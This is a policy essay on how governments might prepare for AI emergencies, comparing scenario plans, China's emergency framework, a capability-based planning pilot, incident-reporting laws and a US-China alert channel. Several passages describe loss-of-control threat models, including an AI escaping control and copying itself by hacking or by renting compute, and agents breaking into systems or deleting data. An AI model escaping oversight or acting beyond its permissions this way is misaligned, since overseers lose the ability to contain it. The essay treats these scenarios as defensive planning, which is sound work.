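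His argument for resilience is stronger, and it makes generic capacity part of a very threat-specific plan. Suppose an uncontained incident would cost $10 trillion, and a shutdown certain to stop it would cost $4 trillion. On expected cost alone, officials should order the shutdown if they think there is more than a 40% chance that the incident is real. If reserves of food, medicine and backup power cut the cost of the shutdown to $2 trillion, the threshold falls to 20%. Officials could then act earlier and on weaker evidence. The reserves would also be useful after an earthquake.

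### Three scenarios with mostly general remedies

An early American proposal falls between threat-specific and general planning. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they considered how the federal government could detect and respond to the threat, then looked for gaps.

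The three scenarios have little in common, but at least eight of the ten recommendations would help in all of them. These include a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats, government auditors inside AI companies, an emergency response unit, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. In the loss-of-control scenario, for example, worried employees don't know whom in government to contact, and a hotline would help with that whatever they were worried about.

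Wasil and colleagues also wanted better protection of model weights against theft and formal plans for specific scenarios, with triggers for activating them. Their approach resembles capability-based planning, but they hand-picked three scenarios and could easily have missed a need that a fourth would have revealed.

### China's plan and an American proposal

China has gone furthest in adding AI to existing emergency arrangements. In February 2025 its National Emergency Response Plan placed "artificial intelligence security" beside earthquakes and infectious diseases on a list of areas that need monitoring and prevention. The country's emergency law divides any response into four phases:

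1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines resemble what all-hazards planning calls a hazard annex.

An AI emergency requires tools that a planning structure shared with earthquakes does not provide. Zhang and colleagues say that Chinese rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want regulators to require safety frameworks from developers, which would strengthen the first two phases and add threat-specific thresholds to a general plan.

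In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data. Regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This is some evidence that regulators can act on an early warning, but they were dealing with a known product and had no attack to contain.

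*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes three general capacities for the US federal government: detecting and understanding new risks (situational awareness), changing rules quickly (policy agility), and being ready to respond to incidents. CNAS would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, the lead agency for AI risks. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, regular exercises with companies, and a review after each incident.

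None of these capacities depends on a particular threat, but CNAS also recommends contingency plans for AI risk scenarios so that officials can act faster. Like China's plan, the proposal includes no method for deciding which response capabilities to build first.

### A pilot of capability-based planning for AI

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question. The five researchers did the work in a summer programme run by Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and published their pilot in August. They used the principles of robust decision making and did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

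They chose four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with hacking. For each class they selected three axes with two possible values each, giving eight combinations, and looked for published scenarios to fit them. They hoped to avoid repeating the American planning scenarios' bias towards terrorism.

| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
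| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse; the harm is tangible or intangible; the AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself |
| Power concentration | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does; the actor is or isn't authorised; the AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does; the actor is or isn't authorised; access is concentrated or diffuse |
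| AI and cyber | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does; access is concentrated or diffuse; the AI acts alone or a human approves |

The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, would fit the combination of an unintended cyber incident, concentrated access and an AI acting alone. Four classes with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations were probably empty. If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers preferred the most severe.

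Each response capability is defined as a function applied to a target. For example, containing a model's deployment would mean cutting off access to the model where people or companies are using it. The full list has 65 capabilities.

The raters answered three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates, about each response capability in each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
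- Could a competent government provide it in time without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it because nothing else could replace it?

They then scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A 3 for effectiveness means that it changes the course of the crisis. A 3 for side effects means severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk.

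Five decision rules turn the ratings into priorities. Each rule counts the share of scenarios in which a response capability qualifies.

| Rule | A response capability qualifies if it is |
|---|---|
| No-regret | At least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Able to change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, and costs only money and effort |
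| Load-bearing | At least partly effective and irreplaceable |
| Worst-case | At least partly effective and irreplaceable, in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Two coordination capabilities, "institutional mobilisation" (presumably getting public bodies to act together) and "international joint action", ranked at or near the top under most rules. If a larger study found the same, a government could start on coordination before deciding how cautious to be.

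The decisive-only rule gave a very different result. Institutional mobilisation qualified in only 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28 in the library, while containing deployment qualified in 32%, or about nine. Coordination helps in most of the scenarios but is rarely decisive. A government that built only coordination could quickly assemble the right people but still be unable to stop the model.

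The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In some of them, 12 of the 13 response capabilities that the team rated were irreplaceable, so the response would fail if any one of the 12 were missing. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time. At 99% each, all 12 would work about 89% of the time. Biological scenarios had far fewer irreplaceable capabilities.

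The team also estimated how often a scenario called for something that a government could not provide without preparing. The rate was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for hacking, where existing institutions could provide more of what was needed.

### How much weight the pilot can bear

The researchers themselves rated 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. The pilot covered a fifth of the 1,820 combinations of scenario and response capability in a full matrix. The researchers present the results as an illustration and hold the ranking "lightly". Rating the other 52 capabilities could easily change the order.

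The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules share many of the same ratings. Anything that qualifies under do-no-harm or decisive-only also qualifies under no-regret, and anything that qualifies under worst-case also qualifies under load-bearing, so some similarity between the rankings is built in. Only seven scenarios counted towards the worst-case rule, so one changed rating could move a result by 14 percentage points.

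Fixed axes make the choice of scenarios easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the axes. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would draw a different set, and that the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results, as it does in other robust decision making. Their preference for severe scenarios probably made drastic measures look more valuable. They did not examine what any government can do now, nor did they say when it should act.

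Even so, the pilot shows that a small team can apply the method to AI, and the contrast between coordination and containment is a useful hypothesis. A next test that would take little effort is to have outside experts rate the same 13 response capabilities without seeing the original scores.

### Sorting the response capabilities

A government with a limited budget needs to know how widely it could use a response capability and whether it could create one during an emergency. The sorting below is a judgement based on the proposals and the experience of 2026, since nobody has measured most of these things.

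| Response capability | Most useful in | Could officials improvise it? |
|---|---|---|
| A lead department for each type of AI crisis | Any AI emergency | Yes, but they would lose time agreeing on one |
| Tested contacts at developers, computing providers and foreign governments | Any AI emergency | Partly, if they can find the right people |
| Public communication | Any AI emergency | Mostly |
| A duty on developers to report incidents | Any AI emergency involving a developer who knows about it | No, it needs a law |
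| Staff who can interpret an AI agent's records | Loss of control and hacking | Only by borrowing them |
| Legal power to order a shutdown at a computing provider | Loss of control and some misuse | No |
| A current list of where copies of a model are running | Loss of control and misuse of a known model | No |
| Disease surveillance and vaccine production | Biological attack | No |
| Offline backups for hospitals and utilities | Hacking, and shutdowns that officials order themselves | No |

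Several items that officials can't improvise are also cheap. Drafting a shutdown power costs far less than building a vaccine factory, but it may take a legislature a year or more. Planners should therefore rank items by how long they take to obtain, as well as by cost and breadth. Otherwise, they could put off a shutdown power until an emergency, when it would be too late to draft one.

The shutdown power would be of little use alone. Officials would have to know which machines the model was running on, convince the provider that the order was genuine, and keep any hospital system on the same machines working. They would also need foreign cooperation if the machines were abroad. Mengesha and colleagues note that cutting off computing is easier for the country that hosts it, so a small state might do better to invest in agreements with its neighbours than in its own shutdown power.

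A response capability that helps in one AI emergency could make another worse. Concentration of power is one of the pilot's four threats, and a government that could order any data centre to close might use that authority against rivals. Time limits and court review would reduce this danger, though the review would need to be quick enough not to delay a genuine order.

For most governments, the best starting point is probably coordination plus the few inexpensive elements of containment that are slow to put in place. The earlier worked comparison similarly combined generic capacity with one missing element. This approach is much less adequate for loss of control, where a dozen elements may be missing instead of one.

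### Are existing cyber plans enough?

A sceptic could say that governments already have plans for computer emergencies, and that a separate AI plan would add paperwork and another set of officials. The incidents of 2026 lend this view some support. Hugging Face handled much of the attack on it with ordinary security measures, and the Medicare breach in Australia was unauthorised access to files, which any cyber plan should cover.

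Australia took roughly this position in December 2025, when its National AI Plan assigned AI incidents to the existing crisis framework. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that the cyber part of that framework doesn't fit. The cyber framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot could coach someone through making a biological weapon without breaching any of these. The framework would put the cybersecurity minister in charge, and officials might call in network specialists when they needed biologists and the model's developer.

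The commentary's other example, a model that evades control and copies itself, is less clear. If the model breaks into computers to do so, it is carrying out a cyberattack and the existing plan applies. If it rents computing power with money it has earned, there may be no breach. Officials might not know for some time which was happening, so they would need a plan that covers both.

In the pilot's ratings, existing institutions seemed able to handle much of a hacking or biological emergency, but much less of a loss of control. The ratings therefore support a middle position, a short AI annex to the national plan, which would be more useful than a separate system. The annex could name the lead department for cases that are not cyberattacks, list contacts at developers and computing providers, and set out who may order a model's withdrawal. The Strategist's proposal is close to this, since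 it would add AI incidents to the existing framework along with a dedicated plan. CNAS similarly recommends that AI companies help update the federal cybersecurity agency's playbooks.

The February 2026 commentary warned that AI companies should not have their first contact with Australia's crisis system during a crisis. The Medicare breach seven months later supported this warning, though better contacts would have helped under either type of plan.

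### What developers must report

A government can't respond to an incident that it doesn't know about, and several jurisdictions have begun to require reports.

| Law | Who must report | Shortest deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
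| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Providers of models that pose a systemic risk | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, under a voluntary code | Now |
| EU rules on high-risk AI systems | Providers of those systems | Two days for the most serious incidents | In practice, probably from 2 December 2027 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mengesha and colleagues state that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that was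 its original starting date.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so Mengesha and colleagues may be formally right. However, the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which providers would have to report under Article 73, though a court or regulator could disagree.

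The rules on general-purpose models were already in force and remained so. They matter more for emergencies like those OpenAI and Anthropic caused, because they cover the models themselves rather than particular uses. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Besides the two-day limit for critical infrastructure, the code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

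These laws would not necessarily have helped Australia. A developer reports to authorities in California, New York or the EU, which then decide whether to tell a victim elsewhere. California's definition of a reportable incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach in which nobody was hurt would probably not have qualified. Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the breach.

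The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, objects that "reporting is not response" and points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. A report sent within 24 hours could wait in an inbox if the recipient has neither the staff to assess it nor the authority to act. California has partly avoided this problem by having reports sent to its Office of Emergency Services, which already coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. The office knows how to mobilise other agencies, but it would need outside help to judge what a model had done.

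### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI.

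A channel like this is generic capacity, because the two governments could use it after a cyberattack, an escaped model or a false alarm. It might be most valuable for preventing a mistaken response to an attack whose source is still unknown, as it was at Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, an American official with a trusted line could at least tell Beijing that Washington had not ordered the break-in and was investigating.

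The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Breaches like those of 2026 could qualify under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold might overwhelm the channel with minor reports, while a high one could mean that nobody has practised using it before the first real crisis.

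Triolo also thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires its AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't disclosed. The United States has state laws requiring such reports but no general federal requirement, so the channel currently depends on companies volunteering information or state officials passing it on.

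EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would run the US-China alert channel or what would follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss the channel at the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

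The two governments could make the channel more useful without agreeing on much else. They could each name a duty officer and two alternates, exchange a test message every month, and rehearse one case in which neither side knows whose model is responsible. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected the control of nuclear weapons, word should reach both leaders quickly. Officials can test whether that would take minutes or days.
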